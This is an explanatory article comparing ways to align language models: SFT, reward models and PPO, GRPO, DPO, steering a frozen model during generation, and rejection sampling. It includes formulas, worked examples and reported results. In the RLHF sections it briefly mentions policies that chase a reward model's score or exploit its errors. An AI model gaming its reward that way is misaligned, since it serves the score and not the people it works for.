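# Aligning language models with their pretraining objective, compared with adding reward models and other networks

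## What does it mean to align a model with its pretraining objective?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers first train it on a very large collection of documents, in a stage called pretraining. They then align it, which means training it further to behave as people want, for instance to answer the question and not make things up. In the best-known approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually build a second network, called a reward model, to score answers, then adjust the language model until its answers score well. Another family of methods does not use a reward model. These methods keep the pretraining objective and put the feedback into the text that the model learns to predict.

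Aligning a model "with its pretraining objective" means using that objective to align it, rather than adding reward models or other networks. The aim is not to make the model imitate internet text more closely.

### The next-token objective

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. To write, it picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Training minimises the negative logarithm of that product, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes as a sum and averages over the training data:

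L(θ) = −Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁; θ)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. This is the next-token objective, also called cross-entropy loss or maximum likelihood.

Take the sentence "The sky is blue", treat each word as one token, and suppose a model gives these (made-up) probabilities:

| Token | Probability, given the tokens before it | Loss (negative natural logarithm) |
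|---|---|---|
| The | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| sky | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| is | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| blue | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The losses add up to 7.82, or 1.96 per token. Half of the total comes from "sky", because many words can follow "The". If training raised the probability of "blue" to 0.80, the loss on that token would fall to 0.22, and the combined probability of all the other candidates ("grey", "falling" and so on) would drop from 0.50 to 0.20. The formula doesn't measure truth, so if the document had read "The sky is green", the same procedure would have raised the probability of "green".

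Researchers often report perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. In the example it is about 7, so the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most other techniques in modern AI use intelligence that comes from this one process of prediction. The essay came with loss figures for 13 OpenAI models, measured on the company's own code. Using those figures, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

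### What a base model does with a question

A base model is a model that has only been pretrained. Pretraining can give it a great deal of knowledge. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model needs some grasp of multiplication to correctly continue a worked solution of 347 × 28. But a base model has no particular tendency to use its knowledge to help a user.

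In Lambert's example, a base model given a question about France's capital continues with the same question about Germany and then Italy instead of answering. That is a good prediction of what follows on a web page full of quiz questions. Lambert also gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model, the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplied George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida and fragments of what look like an encyclopedia's calendar pages. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, had the same problem when used as a commercial product. Fortune (2022) reported that a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old might well produce more phrases like the request.

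Aligning a model with its pretraining objective does not make it honest either. A base model produces plausible text, which is often false. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (Millière, 2025) notes that such models have therefore been compared to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's "bullshitter", who wants to be convincing and does not care what is true.

Making a language model larger does not by itself make it better at following instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 on human feedback and called the result InstructGPT. Raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model is very unlikely to have known more, but it had been trained to follow instructions. The paper calls the language-modelling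 objective "misaligned" because predicting text is a different task from following instructions.

A model that only predicts text can still act as an assistant. Marks and colleagues describe an older technique in which a base model is shown fourteen conversations where an assistant behaves helpfully, followed by the user's question. The model is still predicting text, but the most probable continuation is now a helpful answer. Methods that keep the pretraining objective build on this by changing the model's parameters to alter which text is probable, so no long prompt is needed. Marks and colleagues also suggest that all of post-training (everything developers do after pretraining) mostly refines one character, the Assistant, out of the many that a base model can simulate, though they are unsure how complete that account is.

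### Supervised fine-tuning: new data, same loss

The plainest of these methods is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good answers, wrap them in a fixed format that marks who is speaking, and carry on training. Ouyang and colleagues hired a team of 40 contractors and used demonstrations of good answers for about 13,000 prompts. With x for the prompt and y for the answer, the loss is

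L(θ) = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; θ)

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the pretraining formula but sums over the answer only. Developers mask the prompt, so the model learns to produce "The capital of France is Paris" after the question, but not the question itself. The other differences Lambert lists are matters of degree. SFT uses smaller batches and changes the parameters in smaller steps. For OLMo 2, an open model, the peak step size (the learning rate) was 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT. In an exercise that accompanies Lambert's book, a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model at first rambles and repeats the prompt. After a few hundred steps of SFT, it gives concise answers and then stops.

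However, SFT only gives the model answers to copy. It provides no information about which of two answers is better or what to avoid, and those are the things people find easiest to judge.

### Reward, policy and KL divergence

Reinforcement learning can use such judgements. It turns them into a reward, a number that measures how good an answer is. In its vocabulary the language model becomes a policy, a rule for choosing the next token, and π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x. RLHF usually looks for the policy that maximises

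average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average is over answers that the policy itself writes. The second term is a restraint. A reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy that pursues the score without limit can end up with text that scores well and serves nobody. The penalty therefore holds the policy near a reference model, π_ref, which is a frozen copy of the policy as it stood at the start. A larger β means a shorter leash.

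KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence, in full) measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log (P(x) / Q(x))

Suppose the reference model outputs "yes" to a question half the time and "no" half the time, and the trained policy outputs "yes" 90% of the time. The divergence of the policy from the reference is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. It would be zero if the two distributions were identical. The divergence is not symmetric, so swapping the policy and the reference gives a different value, 0.51.

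The next-token objective, like the penalty in RLHF, involves a KL divergence. Minimising cross-entropy is equivalent to minimising KL(data ‖ model), because the two differ only by the entropy of the data, which does not depend on the model. Pretraining and SFT therefore train the model to match a body of text, while the RLHF penalty discourages it from diverging from an earlier version of itself.

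### Online and offline training

A model can train online, on fresh answers sampled from its current policy, or offline, on a fixed set of answers. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) contrasts the original form of RLHF, which trains online, with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model and, in its standard form, trains offline.

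Offline data are convenient, but as the policy changes, the stored answers become less like what it would now write. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) identifies this shift as a hazard of offline DPO, along with the risk of reinforcing the bad habits of whichever model wrote the samples. According to *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), fresh comparisons help because they expose ranking mistakes that a fixed set can hide. However, the policy can then learn only from the answers it happens to produce. Much training in practice falls between the two approaches, with a new batch of answers generated after each model update.

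None of this determines which loss to use. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a developer samples several new answers to each prompt, keeps the best and runs ordinary SFT on them. The loss is the same as in pretraining, even though the data are new.

### Three questions inside "no extra parameters"

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, presented hindsight relabelling, which changes the instruction after the model has answered so that it describes the answer the model gave. The method needs no "additional parameters except for the original language model". This claim is fair, but it is only about which networks the method needs in memory. Which loss it uses and who judges the answers are separate questions, and a method that does well on one of the three may not do well on the others.

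Zhang and colleagues use a loss close to the pretraining objective. They start with the supervised loss and add a contrastive term, which makes an answer less probable under instructions that belong to other answers, and an entropy term, which keeps the model's samples varied. Reinforcement learning can also include the pretraining objective. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm of early RLHF, and mixed in ordinary next-token updates on pretraining text because the model had been getting worse at some academic language tasks.

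Hindsight relabelling needs only the language model in memory during training, while full RLHF with PPO can involve four networks: the policy, the reward model, the reference model, and a critic, which predicts the reward that an unfinished answer will earn. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the saving over PPO was only the critic and the reference model, because the PPO baseline replaced the reward model with a scripted check that gave 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Other methods can also save memory by not keeping every network loaded at once. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a reward model can score all the answers and be removed from memory before SFT begins. With DPO, a developer can compute the reference model's probabilities once and store them, which, according to Lambert, halves peak memory.

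The model's answers still have to be judged. Zhang and colleagues used a program that compared them with known answers on 12 reasoning tasks. Such a program takes almost no compute, but none exists for a request like "help me calm down before my presentation". They say a learned reward model could supply the feedback instead, which would bring back the extra network, though outside the training loop.

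In most of the popular preference datasets used for DPO, Lambert reports, a frontier model chose the better answer in each pair. A developer who trains a small model on these pairs needs no reward model but still depends on a system that may be many times the size of the policy. The training also passes on that system's biases, and GPT-4 is known to favour long answers and answers that resemble its own. The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two other open models, did not need a model to compare answers. They took the preferred answers from a 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen 3 32B, and the rejected ones from the 0.6-billion-parameter version, on the assumption that the larger model's answers would be better. This method still requires access to the larger model.

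### Two senses of "parameter-efficient"

The phrase "parameter-efficient" is also ambiguous. In this subject it can mean that a method adds no network beyond the language model, but in most of machine learning it means that only a small number of weights are trained, as in low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and learns a correction to it that is the product of two thin matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries, while the two matrices for a rank-8 correction have 65,536 in total, or about 0.4% as many.

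The two properties are independent. Full SFT adds no network, but it trains every weight in the model. PPO with LoRA trains few weights but may still need a critic and a reward model. LoRA also adds parameters, though a developer can merge the correction into W after training. From here on, "parameter-efficient" means adding no network.

The table shows the usual form of each method. Most of them will accept a different judge.

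| Method | What it does | Loss | Networks besides the policy | Usual judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Trains on chosen prompts and answers | Next-token, on answers only | None | Whoever writes or picks the answers |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | Samples several answers and runs SFT on the best | Next-token | None during SFT; often a reward model beforehand | Reward model or answer-checking program |
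| Hindsight relabelling | Rewrites the instruction to fit the answer | Next-token, sometimes with added terms | None | Answer-checking program |
| Control tokens | Labels text "good" or "bad", then asks for "good" | Next-token | None during training; often a classifier beforehand | Classifier, reward model or people |
| Document training | Continues pretraining on documents about good behaviour | Next-token | None | Whoever writes or selects the documents, often with a language model's help |
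| DPO | Favours the better answer in each pair | Pairwise preference loss | Reference model, or its stored probabilities | People or a language model |
| GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) | Compares each answer's reward with the average for its prompt | Reinforcement learning | Reward model unless a program checks answers; often a reference model | Reward model or answer-checking program |
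| PPO | Compares each answer's reward with a critic's prediction | Reinforcement learning | Critic; usually a reward model and a reference model | Reward model trained on human comparisons |

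## What do reward models, critics and steering networks do?

Researchers first used RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games, then on narrow language tasks such as summarising text. Ouyang and colleagues applied it to the much wider range of requests that customers sent to OpenAI, and the resulting model, InstructGPT, has been the standard example since. They started with SFT, then trained a reward model on people's comparisons of outputs, and finally used reinforcement learning to train the language model against that reward model. Other researchers have left the language model unchanged and used a second network to steer it as it generates text.

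### The reward model

The SFT step already suggested that predicting text well and pleasing people are different targets. Ouyang and colleagues trained for 16 passes over their demonstrations. The next-token loss on held-out demonstrations began to worsen after one pass, but further passes kept improving human ratings. They chose the final SFT model by its reward-model score, not its loss.

Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt to provide training data for the reward model. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. The contractors ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts.

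A reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer. The original last layer turns the network's internal representation of the text into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Ouyang and colleagues replaced that layer in a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with one that outputs a single number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey, describes the new layer as a weighted sum of the network's features. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model has 4,096 of these features. They come from pretraining, so the reward model can judge answers using what the network learned by predicting text. In practice, developers train the whole network, not only the new layer.

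Nobody tells the reward model what number an answer deserves. It learns from pairs, through a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Let r(x, y) be the score for answer y to prompt x, with y_w the answer the contractor preferred and y_l the other one. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

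and training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Suppose two answers score 1.2 and 0.2. The difference of 1 implies a 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer. The loss is 0.31 if the contractor preferred that answer and 1.31 if they preferred the other, in which case training moves the two scores towards each other. This is the same cross-entropy loss as in pretraining, except that the network predicts which of two answers a person will pick instead of which token comes next.

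Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same probability. Comparisons therefore determine only the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt, so a score of 1.2 means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by shifting all scores so that the contractors' demonstrations had an average score of zero.

The judgements are noisy. Contractors who ranked the same answers agreed with each other 73% of the time. To check whether the reward model had merely learned the tastes of particular people, Ouyang and colleagues split the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups' rankings and tested them on the fifth's. The models predicted the choices of contractors in the fifth group with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for those in the training groups. The 69.6% is not far below the 73% agreement between contractors, though all the contractors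 came from the same pool.

A reward model can score answers that no person has read. During reinforcement learning, InstructGPT wrote about 256,000 answers to some 31,000 prompts, and the reward model scored all of them. The scores are least trustworthy on answers unlike those that people ranked, and a policy in training keeps producing such answers (a later section covers what happens when it exploits the errors). *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which presents a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a variant of its training that repeatedly retrained the reward model on the policy's latest answers, mixed with 10% of older data, to keep it current with the policy.

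### The penalty and the reference model

The previous section gave the RLHF objective as average reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model. For a single answer, the quantity to maximise is

r(x, y) − β log (π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers. InstructGPT's reference model was the SFT model, and β was 0.02. For example, if the policy makes each token of a 100-token answer 15% more probable than the reference model does, the logarithm is about 14 and the penalty is about 0.28. Training would favor that drift if it raised the reward by one point, but not if it raised it by only 0.1.

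The reference model only supplies π_ref, and penalizing divergence from it did not preserve all of GPT-3's abilities. When Ouyang and colleagues raised β on the 1.3-billion-parameter model to 2.0, a hundred times the usual value, the model still did worse than GPT-3 on some academic benchmarks, even though the reference model in this test was the pretrained GPT-3 itself. Very large penalties also cut the reward sharply. Adding next-token updates on pretraining text worked much better. Ouyang and colleagues used eight pretraining examples for every answer the policy generated. So the best-known demonstration of RLHF used the pretraining objective to preserve abilities that were lost when it relied on an auxiliary network alone.

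The penalised objective has an exact solution, which connects RLHF to the steering methods further on. The best possible policy is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute π* into the objective, which then becomes β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The policy has no influence on Z(x), and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*. In words, the solution starts from the reference model and multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward. If the reference model finds two answers equally likely, their rewards are 1.2 and 0.2, and β is 0.5, the better answer ends up with 88% of the probability.

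Nobody can compute π* directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. Reinforcement learning moves the policy towards π* by trial and error.

### PPO and the critic

The trial and error works as follows. The policy writes an answer, and training makes each token more or less probable according to its advantage, A_t, a number that is positive if the token led to a better result than expected and negative if it led to a worse one. On average, the parameters move in the direction

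A_t × ∇ log π(y_t | x, y₁ … y_t₋₁)

where ∇ (the gradient) is the change in parameters that raises the logarithm fastest. The logarithm is the same one that appears in the next-token loss. As *DeepSeekMath* points out in comparing the methods, SFT is the case where every token has a weight of 1. Reinforcement learning differs in that the policy writes the text itself and in that the weights vary. In particular they can be negative, which lets the model learn from a bad answer that it should not write it.

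Large updates on this basis can wreck a policy. Proximal policy optimisation limits them. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, define ρ_t as the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the answer. PPO then maximises the average of

min( ρ_t A_t , clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t )

The clip function cuts ρ_t off at the two limits, and ε is typically 0.2. If a token had a probability of 0.10 and its advantage is positive, the objective stops rising once the probability reaches 0.12. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability below 0.08 doesn't increase the objective further. The minimum matters when an update has gone in the wrong direction. If the probability of a token with a positive advantage has dropped to 0.05, the unclipped value is smaller, so raising the probability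 still increases the objective.

Schulman and colleagues tested variants of the algorithm on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was −0.39 with no limit on updates, 0.82 with clipping at 0.2, and 0.74 with the best version that used a KL penalty instead of clipping. The policies had only two hidden layers of 64 units each, so these results are weak evidence about language models, but RLHF adopted the algorithm. RLHF uses both clipping and a KL penalty. Clipping limits how far the policy moves from the version that wrote the latest batch of answers, while the KL penalty limits how far it drifts from the SFT model over the whole run.

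The formulas don't specify how to calculate the advantage. A reward of 0.8 could be excellent for a difficult prompt but poor for an easy one, so reinforcing every answer with a positive reward would reinforce many mediocre ones. This would eventually average out, but slowly and with a lot of noise. The critic therefore predicts the final reward, and training measures the advantage against that prediction.

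The critic makes a new prediction after every token, so it can also distinguish good tokens from bad ones within an answer. Suppose the policy is answering "What is 15% of 80?" and has written "0.15 × 80 =", and the critic predicts a reward of 0.7. The policy then writes "14", which is wrong, and the prediction falls to 0.1. That token gets an advantage of −0.6, while the correct set-up before it isn't penalized. Without a critic, the only training signal would be a reward of zero for the whole answer. PPO has a setting that interpolates between calculating advantages from the change in the critic's predictions, as in this example, and calculating them by comparing each prediction with the final reward.

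The table shows the four networks as Ouyang and colleagues used them.

| Network | What it reads | What it outputs | Parameters in InstructGPT | During PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Prompt and answer so far | A probability for every possible next token | 1.3, 6 or 175 billion | Learns |
| Reference model | Prompt and answer so far | The SFT model's probabilities | Same as the policy | Frozen |
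| Reward model | Prompt and finished answer | One score | 6 billion | Frozen |
| Critic | Prompt and answer so far | A prediction of the final reward | 6 billion | Learns |

Ouyang and colleagues used the same size of reward model and critic for every policy, so the three auxiliary networks together had about ten times as many parameters as the smallest policy. They started the critic from a copy of the reward model. They didn't use reward models with 175 billion parameters because these required more compute and had trained unstably, which made them poor starting points for the critic. After training, users interact only with the policy.

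Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a carefully chosen prompt with examples. They preferred it to the 175-billion-parameter SFT model 73% of the time, which is the more informative comparison. But this doesn't isolate the contribution of the extra networks, because the reinforcement learning stage also relied on rankings for 33,000 prompts that SFT didn't use. A next-token method that used those rankings might have made up part of the difference.

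### GRPO: a group average instead of a critic

A critic is a large network that has to learn while the policy is changing. *DeepSeekMath* gives another reason to do without one. In language tasks the reward normally arrives only at the last token, which makes it hard to train a critic to predict accurately at every earlier token. DeepSeek therefore developed group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has no critic, and later used it for a much larger general-purpose model, described in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

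GRPO estimates the expected reward by letting the policy answer the same prompt several times and taking the average. The advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the policy writes four answers to a mathematics problem, and they score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training then makes the two correct answers more probable and the two wrong ones less probable. If only one answer were correct, its advantage would be +1.73 and the others' −0.58 each, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one.

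The group average suits reward models because their scores are only comparable between answers to the same prompt, and subtracting the mean removes any offset. But if all four answers are correct, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, devotes two chapters to this "advantage collapse". *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate also depends on the size of the group and on how varied the rewards are. The way one computes the standard deviation matters too. Dividing by three instead of four inside the square root, a common convention for small samples, changes the advantages in the example from ±1 to ±0.87.

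GRPO also gives up the critic's token-by-token estimates. In its standard form, every token in an answer gets the same advantage, as Lambert explains, so a correct set-up in a wrong solution is penalized as much as the mistake that follows it. With enough samples these errors tend to cancel, since a correct set-up will also appear in many correct solutions. This is one reason developers sample far more answers per prompt for GRPO than for PPO. *DeepSeekMath* used 64. It also tried scoring every step of a solution, which restores some of the detail but needs a reward model that can judge steps.

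The rest of GRPO is close to PPO. It keeps the clipped objective and usually the reference model, but adds the KL penalty directly to the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. The original version also divides each answer's contribution by its length, so a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one. *OR Else* lists a later variant, Dr. GRPO, that corrects the resulting bias towards length.

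GRPO drops the critic but still needs a way to score answers. People often describe it as reinforcement learning without a reward model because its best-known uses are in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. Verma distinguishes training against a learned judge from training against a program, such as a unit test or an exact-match check, and only the program makes a reward model unnecessary. The original GRPO runs used a reward model even though the subject was mathematics. Its developers trained that model from their 7-billion-parameter base model, with labels that came from checking final answers. For requests that no program can judge, GRPO needs a reward model or some other judge, just as PPO does.

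### Steering a frozen model

All of these networks are used during training. Other methods leave the language model's parameters unchanged and use another network while the model writes. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) divides these methods into two groups. Some sample several complete answers and use a reward model to pick the best. Others change the probabilities from which the model picks each token.

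The rule for changing them follows from elementary probability. Let a stand for a property that the finished text should have, for example that it is formal. For a candidate token v, Bayes' rule gives

P(v | text so far, a) = P(v | text so far) × P(a | text so far, v) / P(a | text so far)

The language model already provides P(v | text so far). A classifier can estimate P(a | text so far, v), the chance that the text will turn out formal if v comes next. The denominator is the same for every candidate, so one can ignore it, multiply these two probabilities and rescale the results so they add up to 1.

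Suppose the text so far is "Do you" and only two words can follow:

| Next word | Model's probability | Classifier's estimate that the text ends up formal | Product | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| want | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| prefer | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.63 |

The model would have written "want" most of the time, but with steering it usually writes "prefer". The products add up to 0.38, the denominator missing from the calculation. This means that without steering, the text would have ended up formal 38% of the time.

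This is the method of Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*. Their classifier has to judge unfinished text, so they trained it on every beginning of each example, labelled with how the complete example turned out. As a result it can favour words that only pay off later. They had GPT-2 Medium, a small OpenAI model, complete rhyming couplets from the first lines of 154 Shakespeare couplets, with separate classifiers for metre, rhyme and the end of the sentence. A rule-based checker accepted 44% of the steered lines. It accepted 21% from a version of GPT-2 that the researchers had fine-tuned for the task, and none from plain GPT-2. (Shakespeare got 45%, which mostly shows how narrow the checker was.)

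A classifier of this kind has to read each candidate token separately, and a vocabulary contains tens of thousands, so Yang and Klein considered only the 200 most likely. In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) had scored the whole vocabulary at once. They trained a small language model on text that began with a label, then ran it twice at each step, once with the label they wanted and once with its opposite. Each run gives a probability for every token. If a token is much more likely after "positive" than after "negative", it is evidence of positive text, and Bayes' rule turns the two probabilities into the classifier's estimate. What both runs have in common cancels out, so a steering model trained on film reviews could make passages from books more cheerful without turning them into film reviews. When the same model wrote the text itself, the passages did turn into film reviews.

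Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used two separate small models. They fine-tuned an "expert" on non-toxic comments and an "anti-expert" on toxic ones, and multiplied the base model's probability for each token by

(P_expert / P_anti-expert)^α

where α sets the strength of the steering. They tested it on 10,000 harmless openings with 25 continuations each, and counted how often at least one continuation was toxic according to Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier. For GPT-2 Large the figure was 52%. With steering it was about 12%, even if the expert and anti-expert were much smaller than the model they steered.

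One DExperts baseline used only the pretraining objective. Continuing GPT-2's pretraining on the least toxic 2% of a web corpus lowered the toxicity figure only to 36%. The comparison favors the extra networks, but they also had training data that the baseline lacked. The anti-expert learned what to avoid from about 160,000 toxic comments, while the continued pretraining included no toxic examples. Both the expert and the anti-expert were ordinary language models trained with the usual next-token loss, so DExperts adds networks without adding a new objective. Human raters saw a smaller effect than the classifier did. In direct comparisons with GPT-2, they rated the steered text less toxic only 10 percentage points more often than they rated it more toxic.

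### From classifiers to reward models

These early methods controlled one property at a time, such as tone or toxicity. Replacing the classifier with a reward model can steer generation towards good answers in general. The general rule in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* multiplies each next-token probability by exp(w × r), where r is a score for the text so far and w is a weight. If w is 1/β, this has the same form as the best policy π* under the KL penalty, but for one token at a time. Steering thus has the same target as RLHF, but it computes the adjustment during generation instead of storing it in the model's parameters.

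An ordinary reward model is trained only on complete answers. The ARGS method applies it to unfinished ones, which gives unreliable scores. Another method, Transfer-Q, continues the text from each of ten candidate tokens and scores the continuations, which is slow.

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, built a reward model that scores tokens directly. It has the architecture of a language model, and the reward of an answer is the sum of the log probabilities that it assigns to the answer's tokens:

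r(x, y) = Σₜ log π_r(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The reward model learns from pairs of answers, using the Bradley–Terry loss, to give preferred answers a higher total reward. To generate text, the method multiplies the base model's probability for each token by the reward model's probability, π_r, raised to the power 1/β, then rescales the results so they sum to 1.

The reward must be a log probability, which can never be positive. Xu and colleagues prove that, in principle, this does not limit the preferences a reward can express. Subtracting a suitable constant from all the rewards for a prompt turns any reward function into a log probability without changing the implied preferences or the best policy. The proof is about complete answers, though, and the method rescales after every token, which only approximates the whole-answer distribution.

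In the first experiment, the base model and the reward model each had 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 judged answers to 300 prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. Against the same base model trained with DPO, GenARM won 48% of comparisons and lost 45%, which is a draw on 300 prompts. ARGS won 24% and lost 71% against the same opponent. A second experiment tested whether a small network can steer a large one. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model steering a 70-billion-parameter model, GenARM achieved more than 70% of the improvement that the large model gained from DPO training. It also beat generating 16 complete answers and keeping the one with the highest reward.

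Rewards can be mixed when the model is used. Xu and colleagues trained one reward model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and could adjust the balance between them by changing the exponents, without retraining. This performed about as well as reinforcement learning that had to be rerun for every new mixture. *PARM* (2025) replaces the set of reward models with a single one that takes the desired mixture into account, and *UniARM* (2026) builds on this idea.

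### What steering gains and what it costs

Steering leaves the base model's parameters unchanged, so they keep everything the model learned in pretraining. A developer can also switch the steering off, change its strength or replace it. Training the steering network can take little data and compute. Liu, Sap and colleagues substantially reduced toxicity with an expert and anti-expert trained on a sample equivalent to about 650 comments, in around three minutes on one graphics processor.

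Most of these methods need only the base model's output probabilities. Liu, Sap and colleagues steered Ada, a version of GPT-3 that they could reach only through OpenAI's interface, which showed them just the 100 most likely tokens at each step. The share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 52% to 11%. The networks must divide text into the same tokens so that their probabilities can be multiplied, and developers cannot use the method through an interface that hides the probabilities.

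A steering network adds computation for every token, because it has to run alongside the main model. RLHF takes a lot of computation during training, but afterwards the policy runs at the same speed as before. The added work depends mainly on the relative sizes of the two networks, since the computation for one token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. A 7-billion-parameter steering network adds about 10% to the work of a 70-billion-parameter model and doubles that of a 7-billion-parameter one. In tests by Krause and colleagues, a 345-million-parameter steering model raised the time per token of a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 from 0.060 to 0.095 seconds. PPLM, an older method that repeatedly adjusts the model's internal state at each step, took 3.1 seconds per token.

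Generation times vary just as widely among reward-based methods. On one graphics processor, GenARM took 7.3 seconds to generate 128 tokens, while Transfer-Q took 131 seconds. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) reports an average of 14 seconds per response with ARGS, in different tests.

Some recent methods intervene at only a few points in an answer, since most tokens are uncontroversial. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) presents a method that uses the reward model to help choose a few tokens and inserts them at a small number of positions. It also describes related work that intervenes only where the model is uncertain about the next token, because evidence suggests that alignment failures are most likely there. Intervening only there would miss mistakes the model makes confidently.

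## How can failed answers become training examples?

Reinforcement learning can make a bad answer less probable, but SFT on a wrong answer trains the model to repeat it. The simplest fix is to discard wrong answers. In 2023, two overlapping groups at the University of California, Berkeley, instead kept the wrong answers and changed the text around them so that each became a suitable response to a different request.

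### Rejection sampling keeps only the successes

In each round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the model trains on the best of its own answers, which in mathematics usually means the correct ones, and then writes new answers for the next round. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) call this method RAFT, for reward-ranked fine-tuning, in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*. STaR, an older, related method, uses one answer per problem and restarts from the original model for each round of training. For difficult problems, STaR can also put the correct answer in the prompt, so the model only has to write the reasoning that leads to it.

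Discarding failed answers wastes the most attempts on hard prompts. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, four attempts have only a 19% chance of including a correct answer, and without one the problem contributes no training examples. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) points out that giving every prompt the same number of attempts biases the remaining examples towards easy prompts. With four attempts each, a problem that the model solves 90% of the time yields 3.6 examples on average and one that it solves 10% of the time yields 0.4, so the model trains mostly on problems it can already solve.

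Xiong and colleagues tested how much the discarded answers matter by training two models on mathematics problems. Each model generated four answers per problem, and a program checked them. The researchers tuned the settings of each method separately. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks. Reinforce is the basic form of reinforcement learning, without a critic. RAFT++ adds PPO's probability ratio and clipping to RAFT, but still trains only on correct answers.

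| Method | Treatment of wrong answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | Discards them | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | Discards them | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Reinforce | Makes all of them less probable | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | Compares them with a critic's prediction | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | Compares them with the group's average | 56.3% | 28.4% |

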